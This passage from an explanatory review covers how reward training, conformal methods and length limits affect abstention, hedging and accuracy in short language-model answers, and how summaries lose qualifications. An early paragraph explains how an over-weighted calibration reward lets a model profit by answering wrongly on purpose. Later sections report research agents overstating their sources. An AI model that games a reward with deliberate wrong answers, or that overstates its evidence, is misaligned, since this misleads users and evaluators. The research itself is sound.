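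On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell to 3 percentage points, compared with 37 after training with a right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% against 63.0%. On six other question sets, the gap was still 21 points, less than half the gap with the right-or-wrong reward.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose if the reward gives calibration too much weight relative to correctness. Suppose the squared calibration terms count double. A model that is 30% sure and says so has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near zero earns about 0. If the grader treated "I don't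 know" as wrong, it would earn the same as an invented date. RLCR weights correctness and calibration equally, which avoids rewarding deliberately wrong answers over honest attempts.

For short answers, the choice between RLCR and RLEC depends on whether software or the model applies the confidence threshold. RLCR needs software to compare the model's stated confidence with the threshold, while RLEC needs only the prompt. In He and colleagues' comparison with the 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods made similar numbers of errors at the same coverage. RLCR's model stated its confidence only in steps of 10%, so software could not adjust its caution as finely as RLEC allowed. But RLCR, unlike RLEC, provides a number that can appear in the answer, as in "1958 (90%)".

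### What happens when length costs points

The most detailed evidence on length penalties comes from research on reasoning. In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in fewer tokens. For each problem, they recorded the length of the model's shortest correct response so far. A correct response earns a reward of 1 if it is at most 10% longer than this record. A longer correct response earns a smaller reward, r_pen, and a wrong one earns 0. A lower r_pen is therefore a harsher penalty. The table shows results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

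| Reward for a long correct response | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.0 | 4,636 | 27.9 | 12,019 |
| 0.7 | 84.8 | 2,343 | 35.8 | 7,557 |
| 0.5 | 82.2 | 1,417 | 28.8 | 5,350 |
| 0.3 | 70.4 | 651 | 16.9 | 2,781 |
| 0 | 43.6 | 314 | 7.9 | 1,510 |

A mild penalty halved response length on MATH-500 and improved accuracy. At 0, a correct response that is slightly too long earns no more than a wrong one, and the model learned to write short, mostly wrong responses. A lucky guess may make this worse, because one very short correct response permanently lowers the length limit for that problem.

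This experiment had no option to abstain and counted the reasoning as well as the answer toward length, so it can't show directly how a limit on the visible answer affects abstention. Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Not sure", which can signal doubt, did become 79% less frequent in the reasoning. Models often write these words when nothing is wrong, so losing them may do no harm, but software that looks for doubt in the reasoning would have fewer of them to detect.

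We can use the reward formulas to work out what would happen if abstention were an option. This is inference, not an experimental result. Suppose an error costs λ, abstaining earns 0 and a correct answer that exceeds the length limit earns only r. Answering at that length is worthwhile when

q > λ / (r + λ)

With λ = 1, the threshold is 50% when r = 1, 67% when r = 0.5 and 100% when r = 0. A discount on long answers would therefore make the model abstain more on questions that need long answers, even when it is quite likely to be right. An ordinary per-token penalty can make abstention more or less likely, depending on whether the answer or the abstention is longer.

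Dividing by the standard deviation causes a problem here too. Suppose all four replies in a group are abstentions, three with 3 tokens and one with 60, and the penalty is only 0.001 points per token. Because the rewards take only two values, the size of the difference between them cancels out, just as the target did. The long abstention gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a single wrong answer would get in a group with three correct ones. A tiny penalty could therefore remove helpful explanations such as "I don't know the day, but the university's website may list it". Without the division, which RLEC leaves out, a small penalty would have a small effect.

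A length penalty is also likely to remove hedges. A grader that marks answers only as right or wrong gives "Probably 1958" and "1958" the same score, so the penalty for the extra word leaves the hedged answer with a lower total reward. To preserve hedges, the reward must give credit for them, as RLCR's reward does for accurate confidence numbers.

A length penalty is less likely to discourage coarser answers, because they are often shorter. A large enough penalty could make them too common. Suppose a correct full date earns 1 point and a correct year earns 0.54, as on Ellinger and Groh's scale. A model that is sure of the full date will still give it unless the penalty exceeds 0.23 points for each of the two extra words, and a developer is unlikely to set it that high.

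### Designs for short answers

None of these training methods combines a reward for abstaining with a penalty for the length of the visible answer. Reinforced Hesitation comes closest. In its puzzle experiments, a response that exceeded 4,096 tokens, including the reasoning, received half the penalty for a wrong answer, while an abstention received no penalty. A model that could not finish within the limit therefore had a reason to say "I don't know". The designs below are untested proposals.

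Developers could exempt abstentions from the length penalty. If the penalty is μ per answer token and the answer has A tokens, the threshold becomes (λ + μA)/(1 + λ). The model would then no longer have a reason to guess just to avoid the penalty for a long explanation of what it doesn't know. With λ = 1, μ = 0.01 and a 20-token answer, the threshold is 0.6 however long the abstention is, compared with 0.30 when a 60-token abstention is penalised too. But the exemption encourages padding, and a model might hide a guess in the extra words, as in "I don't know, but perhaps May 19". Developers would need to limit the length of exempt abstentions, and the grader would have to count such a reply as an answer.

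It seems better to penalize only words beyond the shortest truthful reply. "May 19, 1958" and "I don't know" would then incur no length penalty, so the threshold would return to λ/(1 + λ). ExpThink tested part of this idea by keeping a record of the shortest correct response. The full version would need a separate record for each kind of reply, since otherwise "1958" would set the limit for the full date. For a question with a false premise, the shortest truthful reply must include the correction. Setting the limit from several short replies would also be safer than using a single record.

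Moon found that asking one model for an answer of a few words undid nearly all the abstention it had learned, which suggests that a model needs to practise abstaining under the length limits it will face. Training could provide this practice by posing each question with no limit, a limit of 50 words and a limit of ten. Software could cut the reply off at the limit and grade only what remains. Both "1958" and "I don't know" fit into ten words, so this method would need no length penalty and would not shift the threshold for abstaining. It would also reward a model for putting a correction or an abstention at the start of its reply.

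Researchers can test such a model by comparing the questions it abstains on with a ten-word limit and with no limit. These should be nearly the same, because a word limit doesn't change how likely the model is to know when Mark Bils was born. Researchers should also include limits the model never saw in training and check that it doesn't abstain on everything.

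## What can conformal methods guarantee about a short answer?

Reward training can make a model more cautious, but it doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. For example, the model that He and colleagues trained to follow stated confidence targets missed them by a wide margin on short factual questions. Conformal methods leave the model unchanged and use questions with known answers to set a threshold in the software around it. A proof then bounds the software's average failure rate on new questions. The proof holds even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, but only if the new questions come from the same source as the old ones.

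### How split conformal prediction works

The basic method, split conformal prediction, returns a set of answers. Suppose a developer has 99 questions that were not used in training, each with a fixed list of possible answers. The developer wants the set to include the true answer for 90% of new questions.

1. **Score the true answers.** Software gives the true answer to each held-out question a score that is higher when the model finds the answer less plausible. One simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that answer.
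2. **Find the threshold.** Software sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest.
3. **Build the set.** For a new question, the set includes every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A question whose options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 gets a set of two answers.

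To see why this works, add the score of the new question's true answer to the other 99. If all 100 questions come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. The set includes the true answer when the rank is 90th or lower, which happens 90% of the time. (With tied scores, it happens at least that often.) For n held-out questions and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank

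(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If α = 10% and there are fewer than nine held-out questions, this rank is greater than n, so the set must include every answer on the menu.

The method needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally likely. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores make the sets larger. The 90% inclusion rate is an average over the possible choices of held-out questions. The true rate varies from one set of 99 to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

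Free text has no fixed set of answers to check, so researchers have adapted the method to produce lists, abstentions, shorter texts or vaguer claims.

### Lists of possible answers

The method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds a list of answers by sampling them from the model one at a time. It discards an answer if its estimated quality is below one threshold or if its similarity to an answer already on the list is above another. Sampling stops when confidence in the whole list reaches a third threshold, or after 20 samples.

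Learn-Then-Test (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) sets all three thresholds together. It tries many combinations on the held-out questions and counts how often each produces a list with no acceptable answer. It keeps a combination only if such lists are rare enough to make a true failure rate above the allowed one implausible.

Suppose the allowed failure rate is 10%, and the developer accepts a 5% risk of passing a bad combination. With 100 held-out questions, a single combination passes if it fails on at most four. Five failures are too many, because a combination with a true failure rate of 10% would fail five times or fewer in 5.8% of such tests. Trying many combinations requires a stricter test to keep the risk of passing any bad one at 5%. Software then picks a passing combination that gives short lists and wastes few samples. If none passes, the method returns nothing.

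Quach and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, an open model from 2023, on TriviaQA. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. Using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop sampling produced lists that were, on average across the targets, less than half as long as those from a fixed number of samples.

Lists grow as the model becomes less sure, so they may not fit in a short answer. Suppose each sampled answer independently has a 30% chance of being right. Seven samples would bring the chance of missing the true answer below 10%, but a ten-word answer has room for only four dates from the same year, and four samples would all be wrong 24% of the time. A cap on the list therefore limits how low an error rate a developer can promise, and Quach and colleagues make the same point about their cap on samples. Real samples aren't independent, so a model that keeps repeating one wrong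 date may need many more than seven samples.

### Answering or abstaining

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that returns either one answer or an abstention. In the experiments, the model gives its main answer and then ten more with some randomness. The same model judges how many of the ten match the main answer, and the method abstains if the count is below a threshold τ.

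Conformal risk control chooses the lowest τ for which

(wrong answers shown on held-out questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 held-out questions and α = 10%, the software can show up to nine wrong answers on those questions. The calculation adds 1 to the number of wrong answers in case the new question also produces an error. The method works because raising the confidence threshold τ can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but can never create a wrong answer.

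On average, at most 10% of new questions will then get a wrong answer. The 10% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. The researchers tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. With 3,200 held-out questions and a 10% limit, one version of the match count gave wrong answers to 8.2% of all questions and abstained on 11.7%, so its selective risk was about 9.3%. With only 15 held-out questions, the formula allows no errors on them, and the system abstained on about half of the puzzles.

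The user sees only the short answer or "I don't know", not the extra samples. The extra samples may be unnecessary when answers are short. On TriviaQA, the probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no extra samples, worked about as well as match counts. Match counts worked much better on Temporal Sequences, where the model often wrote long answers.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that a share of all questions is the wrong thing to limit. Users can see whether the system has answered, so they care more about how often its answers are right. Their method first fixes the share of questions to answer and then calculates a lower bound on accuracy among those answers. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the bound is

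(share of correct answers kept × share of all answers that are correct) / share of questions answered.

Suppose 60 of 100 held-out answers are correct, and the threshold keeps 60 answers, including 54 of the correct ones. The bound is then 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 90%. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because this calculation treats the observed 60% as the model's true accuracy, and an estimate from 100 questions could easily be 5 points too high. In tests on six datasets, the method's answers were right 75% of the time on average, the best of the methods compared.

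*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also limits the error rate among the answers shown. Such a limit can require a lot of abstention. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of models that write database queries, cites a minimum proved by Kotte. If a model gets a share μ of questions wrong and the limit on selective risk is α, the system must abstain on at least

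(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. The model in the ten-question example got 40% wrong, so a 10% limit would require abstaining on at least a third of the questions. Even that assumes that the system abstains only on questions the model would get wrong. In the example, abstaining on the less certain half still left a selective risk of 20%.

### Removing doubtful claims

A longer answer can lose its doubtful parts and keep the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this in four steps:

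1. **Split.** GPT-4 writes an answer and divides it into separate claims.
2. **Score.** GPT-4 writes five more answers, and each claim's score is the number of these that also contain it.
3. **Calibrate.** For each held-out question, software finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true, and stays true at all higher thresholds. It then sorts these thresholds and picks one by rank, as in split conformal prediction.
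4. **Filter.** For a new question, software removes the claims that score below the threshold, and GPT-4 merges the others into a text.

With α = 10%, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claim, on average. This is stricter than requiring 90% of the individual claims to be true, since one false claim makes the whole answer count as an error.

The researchers tested 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked every claim by hand. Filtering raised the share of biographies without a false claim from under a third to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points. For mathematics problems, removing about a tenth of the steps had a similar effect. When they calibrated on a random half of each dataset and tested on the other half, the share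 of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points. A developer with only 25 held-out questions could therefore end up well below the target.

Filtering makes answers shorter. For example, when GPT-4 was asked about John Estes, it described four people with that name. The filtered answer kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, with his years of birth and death.

However, removing claims one by one can break an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model finds two expressions for the slope of a line and sets them equal. The filter removed the second expression but kept the step "Setting these equal". In the paper's method, GPT-4o maps which claims depend on which. The method then considers only selections in which every claim appears with the claims it depends on,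 and calibrates the threshold on those selections.

On mathematics problems, about 90% of the filtered solutions were correct and coherent, and they kept nearly 80% of the original claims. But with a target of 90%, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer. The other 36% would be useless to a user who sees only a short answer.

The filter could still be useful on hidden reasoning. When the researchers gave GPT its own filtered solution and asked it to fill in the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% at the strictest setting. Filtering that ignored dependencies lowered it only to 26%. The 10% is a measured rate that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover, because the model writes new text after the filtering.

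### Giving a less specific answer

Removing claims can improve a single-claim answer only by turning it into an abstention. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) instead replace the claim with a vaguer one. They sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3 8B and clustered them by meaning.

The software starts with the largest cluster and adds others one or a few at a time, closest in meaning first, so that each set contains the one before it. In the paper's example, the question is when Brexit happened and the most common answer is 2020. The software adds 2019 next, even if 2016 is more common, because 2019 and 2020 are easier to describe together. For each set, GPT-4o then writes a claim that should fit all the answers in it and none outside it.

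A threshold sets how many of the 100 samples the claim must cover. A higher threshold gives a larger set and usually a vaguer claim. Conformal risk control would be the simplest way to choose the threshold, but it requires that raising the threshold never turns a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-4o's claims don't always meet this condition. For example, it might write "a capital in eastern Europe" for one set and "a historic city in Ukraine" for the next larger set. If the true answer is Warsaw, the first claim is right and the second is wrong. Learn-Then-Test checks each threshold separately, so it doesn't need accuracy to rise with the threshold.

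The researchers calibrated the method on half of SimpleQA and tested it on the other half. They set error-rate limits from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest guaranteed only 45% accuracy. Accuracy on the test half stayed within the guaranteed range. The method also worked on Natural Questions. Simply telling Llama to be less specific worked badly, because it often replaced names with words such as "someone".

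Vaguer claims can be longer. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the method replaced "Kiev / Kyiv" with "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". At 11 words, the replacement would exceed a ten-word limit.

Dates avoid both problems. If "May 19, 1958" is true, so are the shorter answers "May 1958" and "1958". If software always shortens dates in the same order, from day to month to year, a right answer can't become wrong, so conformal risk control is enough. Mohri and Hashimoto describe an earlier method of this type by Angelopoulos and colleagues, for labels arranged in a tree. Places also form a tree, from town to country.

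### What a length limit does to the guarantee

Suppose a developer calibrates a list method so that 90 of 100 lists contain the true answer. A form allows only ten words, so software replaces the 40 lists that are too long with "I don't know". If all ten lists that lack the true answer are among the 60 that fit, the error rate among the lists shown is 10/60, or 16.7%. This is the worst case, but errors could easily concentrate in short lists, because a model that confidently repeats a wrong answer produces a short list.

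The system would still show wrong answers to only 10% of all questions, as with conformal abstention. A developer who wants to limit selective risk has to apply the ten-word limit to answers to the held-out questions too, then test the error rate among the answers that fit. If one fixed setting answers 60 of 100 held-out questions, a 10% limit at 95% confidence allows only one error. Even with no errors, the test needs at least 29 answered questions.

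Shortening text after calibration can change its meaning, although some cuts are safe.

| Output | Cut made after calibration | Does the guarantee survive? |
|---|---|---|
| List | "May 19 or August 15" becomes "May 19" | No, the cut may remove the true answer |
| Single answer | "50 million" becomes "50" | No, a right answer becomes wrong |
| Filtered claims, cut between claims | "Born in 1899. Died in 1977." becomes "Born in 1899." | Yes, the remaining claim is still true |
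| Filtered claims, cut within a claim | "She was a senator's aide" becomes "She was a senator" | No, the claim has changed |
| Reasoning, cut after a complete step | The last steps disappear | Yes, but the final answer may be missing |
| Less specific answer | "The 1950s or 1960s" becomes "The 1950s" | No, the answer is now more precise |

Filtering can meet its accuracy target and still discard claims it could have kept. Rubin-Toles and colleagues filtered claims individually, then removed any whose supporting claims had been filtered out. The results were often more accurate than the target required, but they kept fewer claims than solutions from the method that accounts for dependencies between claims during calibration.

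Asking for brevity in the prompt can also invalidate the threshold, because it changes the model's answers and confidence. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a different prompt change on Qwen3-4B. When they calibrated a threshold for 10% selective risk with an ordinary prompt and then asked the model to reason step by step, selective risk rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Rewording the prompt in formal language did almost no harm. None of these studies tested a length instruction, but Moon found that asking for a brief reply can sharply reduce abstention. The safest approach is to calibrate with the exact prompt, length limit and cut-off that users will get.

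### When the mix of questions changes

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of questions. If a system answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, with error rates of 2% and 18%, it meets a 10% limit overall. But someone who asks only hard questions gets nearly twice as many errors as the limit allows. If hard questions become more common, the overall error rate can also exceed the limit.

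Salem and colleagues tested a single threshold on multiple-choice science questions. They set it using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. Selective risk exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's average risk was 9.9%, so many of its violations were probably small. The researchers had sorted questions into difficulty levels by the model's own confidence, which might have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, risk still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced violations to between 0% and 2% of trials for Qwen and Llama, whichever model's confidence defined the levels.

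Separate thresholds don't ensure that all groups meet the limit at once, because each threshold has its own risk of failure. The researchers' full method, HG-CRC, divides the allowed 5% risk of failure among the groups. It tries the threshold for the most specific group first and falls back on a broader one if necessary. The table shows results in percent when the mix of questions stayed the same.

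| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Selective risk | Coverage, HG-CRC | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9 | 7.0 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 6.7 | 47.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 2.5 |

HG-CRC eliminated violations for Qwen and Llama, but it was far more cautious than a 10% limit requires. For every hundred questions, it avoided about 5 errors with Qwen but lost about 32 correct answers. That is worthwhile only if the error penalty is above about 6, unless protecting each group matters for its own sake.

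Even without a change in the mix, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although the maximum should have been 5%. The researchers attribute this to the small number of held-out questions. Another possible cause is that their software tried 100 thresholds and kept the most permissive one that passed, without the correction for repeated tests that Learn-Then-Test requires.

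Making groups smaller cannot fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for every individual question is generally impossible with a limited number of held-out examples. Developers therefore have to choose groups large enough to test. A new subject also needs its own examples. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama to a new set of questions and calibrated only on examples from that set, 25 examples were too few for it to answer anything. It answered 28% of the questions with 50 examples and 70% with 500.

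### Correct answers that contain almost nothing

Most of these guarantees limit errors without requiring the answer to be useful. A system that always abstains never gives a wrong answer, and a text with every claim removed contains no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that a demanding target can leave their method's outputs uninformative or even empty.

Vaguer answers can fail in the same way. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to rewrite claims at a requested level of confidence. At a moderate level, it rewrote "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to give only the year. At a higher level, it wrote that Díaz was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". This second version would be hard to prove wrong, but it is almost twice as long as the original and gives almost no information.

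Some later methods relax the guarantee to keep more of the answer. According to Rubin-Toles and colleagues, a method by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) lowers the guaranteed level of correctness for some questions so that enough text remains. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also develops an adaptive way to filter claims. When the level varies, the user needs to know which level applies to a given answer, and a ten-word reply has little room to state it. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried guaranteeing that a certain fraction of the remaining claims, rather than all of them, were true, but this gained little.

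The guarantee also depends on how the held-out answers are marked. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a language model to compare answers with the key on Temporal Sequences. After checking 100 of its decisions by hand, they calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, a gap equal to half of a 10% error limit. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* raises the same issue for database queries, where the reported risk depends on the labels used to mark them. Marking errors can also make a system too cautious. When Salem and colleagues deliberately corrupted 10% of the labels, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to under 9%.

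With Learn-Then-Test, a developer can discourage empty answers without weakening the guarantee, because several settings may pass the test and the developer can choose any of them. Quach and colleagues used this freedom to get short lists with few wasted samples. A developer who needs dates in ten words could instead choose the passing setting with the highest average informativeness, which would favor a setting that answers "1958" over one that answers "the twentieth century" whenever both meet the error limit.

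## What should be left out when several claims compete for space?

When an answer is a single claim, such as "1958", the model only has to decide whether to give it and how precise to be. A 50-word biography contains several claims that compete for space, so even one that is very likely to be true may not be worth including.

### Why brevity helps a biography but not a correction

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length. Software split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia, then against Google's search results if Wikipedia didn't confirm them. Factual precision, the share of facts the software could confirm, was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of 140 other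 subjects, such as viruses, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9% between 100 and 500 words.

The researchers tested three possible causes, one of which was that an early error leads to later ones. They made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The next sentence was only 0.5 points less accurate than usual, and everything after the first sentence was slightly more accurate on average.

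The amount of text the model had already written made little difference to its accuracy. A 200-word section on a person's career was 92.5% accurate after 100 words about their early life and 92.3% accurate after about 400.

The explanation that held up best was that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. Precision rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points when the model split the same number of words between two topics, such as early life and career, instead of using them all on one. One of the study's examples doesn't fit this explanation, though. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly said he became a chief justice in 2009, but the 100-word version dated the appointment to February 2010, so the model apparently had a better date that it didn't use in the longer version.

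The averages also hide where the errors start. If the number of facts grows in step with the number of words, the second hundred words are about 90% accurate, and so are the next three hundred. Nearly all of the decline therefore happens early, probably because a biography opens with safe facts such as nationality and profession. With an error penalty of 1, the extra claims are still well worth adding, since each has an expected score of about 0.8. At a penalty of 9, where the threshold is 90%, they are worth almost nothing. (These figures come from a single model that is now old.)

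In a biography, the model chooses the claims, so it can drop the weakest ones when the limit is tighter. If a request contains a false premise, though, the user has already made the claim, and it goes uncorrected if the model says nothing about it. The correction has to compete for space with the text the user asked for. A limit can therefore make biographies more accurate but also leave more false premises uncorrected, as happened in the tests of concise prompts. When space is short, a model should give corrections high priority, especially since "Launched in 2012, not 2008" takes only five words.

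### Filling a limited space

Suppose a model has three claims to choose from and a limit of 26 words. With an error penalty of 1, a claim with probability q of being true has an expected score of 2q − 1.

| Claim | Words | Chance of being true | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| B | 14 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The three claims together take 36 words, so at least one must be left out. Hedging B with a phrase such as "according to some reports" adds four words. The next table compares the possible pairs, first with all claims counting equally and then with B counting triple, as it might if it answers the user's main question. When B counts triple, it earns 3 points if true and loses 3 if false.

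| Pair | Words | Score, equal weight | Score, B triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 26 | 1.36 | 2.16 |
| A and C | 22 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| B and C | 24 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| A and hedged B | 30 | Too long | Too long |
| Hedged B and C | 28 | Too long | Too long |

With equal weights, the best choice is A and C, even though they leave four words unused. If B has triple weight, the best choice is A and an unhedged B. The text then gives no warning that B has a 30% chance of being false, because A and a hedged B don't fit within the word limit.

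A shorter hedge could change this. "Probably" adds one word, so C and a hedged B would take 25 words. If a hedge halves the loss from a false claim, the hedged B is worth 3 × 0.7 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 1.65, and the pair scores 2.45, more than A and the unhedged B. The benefit depends on the scoring, because a grader that ignores hedges would give the pair only 2.00.

A claim can be too doubtful to include even if it is important. If a false claim loses 3 points instead of 1, B's expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and tripling B's weight lowers that to −0.6. The model should then leave B out, or at least reword it, even if there is room for it.

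Computer scientists call this kind of choice a knapsack problem. With three claims, anyone can list all the combinations, and software can handle much longer lists. It's harder to estimate how likely each claim is to be true and how much it matters to the reader.

### How summaries lose their qualifications

Summarizing is a common example of this problem. A qualification, such as who took part in a trial or how long it lasted, is easy to drop because the sentence usually reads just as well without it.

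Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened the conclusions by applying a result to a whole category of people instead of those studied, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment for this group and omitted the doses and the 26-week period.

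Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 89 of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 46 by DeepSeek. Only the three Claude models showed no significant difference from the abstracts they summarized.

The researchers also compared models with people, using 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 55% of the models' would. The gap might have been smaller if press officers had written the human summaries, since they have more reason to exaggerate than experts writing for other experts.

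Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's count of broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Nobody has established why the instruction backfired.

Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict standard, under which changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a broader conclusion, although few readers would notice the difference. They did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. They also found that these conclusions often kept hedges such as "may" or "suggests", so a summary can sound cautious and still leave out the limits on who or what a result applies to.

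Summarizing a text seems to remove some kinds of hedges more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, reports that summarizing the transcripts reduced hedging overall. Conversational hedges became rarer, while formal ones became somewhat more common.

### Is lack of space to blame?

Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the length of the summaries, so their results can't show whether a tighter limit removes more qualifications. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) gives more direct evidence from company reports. Context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in the section where managers discuss their results, but only 9% of the facts in summaries with a fixed length limit. The loss was smaller for transcripts of earnings calls, which are shorter, so more of their facts fit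 within the same limit.

However, models also overstate their sources in long answers. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied systems that search the web and write long, cited reports. A judge model rated how far each main conclusion went beyond the cited documents, from 1 (not at all) to 5. Across four sets of questions, about a quarter of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, as did about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

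Part of the problem was that the systems opened few of the documents they cited, 19% for GPT Luna 5.6 and 2% for Claude Sonnet 5, so they often had only a search snippet to work from. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to calibrate their claims, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. The improved reports were also 30% to 40% longer, so keeping qualifications probably takes space, even if lack of space isn't the main reason models drop them.

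*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) discusses the same loss in the short memories that AI systems keep of earlier conversations. It argues that software for shortening text can't tell a hedge from padding when both are ordinary prose, and it questions the usual practice of storing doubt inside the remembered sentence. One alternative would be to record confidence in a separate field, which software could leave unchanged while shortening the sentence.

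### Apple's news alerts

In the best-known failure of very short summaries, an iPhone notification generated by Apple's software falsely told some BBC readers in December 2024 that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple first promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. In January 2025, after more criticism, it suspended them for news and entertainment apps.

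The Mangione alert described an invented event, but a summary can also mislead by dropping a qualification. Willison (2024) notes that the software shortened a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". "Netanyahu arrest warrant" would have been accurate and only one word longer.

Apple brought the summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. Users could choose whether to include news apps, and they saw a red warning that summarization might change the meaning of headlines, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. The public release also includes the feature, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*. The warning helps users decide whether to turn summaries on, but it can't show which summaries are wrong.

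### Choosing sentences from several drafts

One remedy is to let the model write freely and make the cuts afterwards. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, do this in three steps:

1. **Write.** A model produces several summaries of the same source.
2. **Score.** Software splits them into sentences and estimates how relevant each one is, how well the source supports it and how much it overlaps with the others.
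3. **Select.** Software picks a set of sentences within a limit and puts them in the order of the source.

In its general form, the selection maximizes

total quality of the chosen sentences − α × total overlap between them

where quality combines relevance and support, and α sets how heavily repetition counts. The second term is missing from the example with claims A, B and C, which treats each claim as separate. Two sentences that report the same fact are worth little more than one.

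On Multi-News, where each summary draws on several news articles, the method raised Llama-3-8B's score on an automatic check of source support from 60.5 to 83.2, though the selected summaries shared fewer words with the human-written reference summaries. Some rise on automatic checks was expected, because the method selects sentences by an automatic estimate of support. Human raters, who provide better evidence, preferred the selected summaries more often and rated them more consistent with the source but slightly less coherent.

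The method has two weaknesses for very short answers. The limit is on the number of sentences, so a long sentence counts the same as a short one. The main version uses every sentence it is allowed if it has enough candidates, even when leaving space empty would score higher, as it did with A and C. Selection also can't add a caveat that none of the drafts contained.

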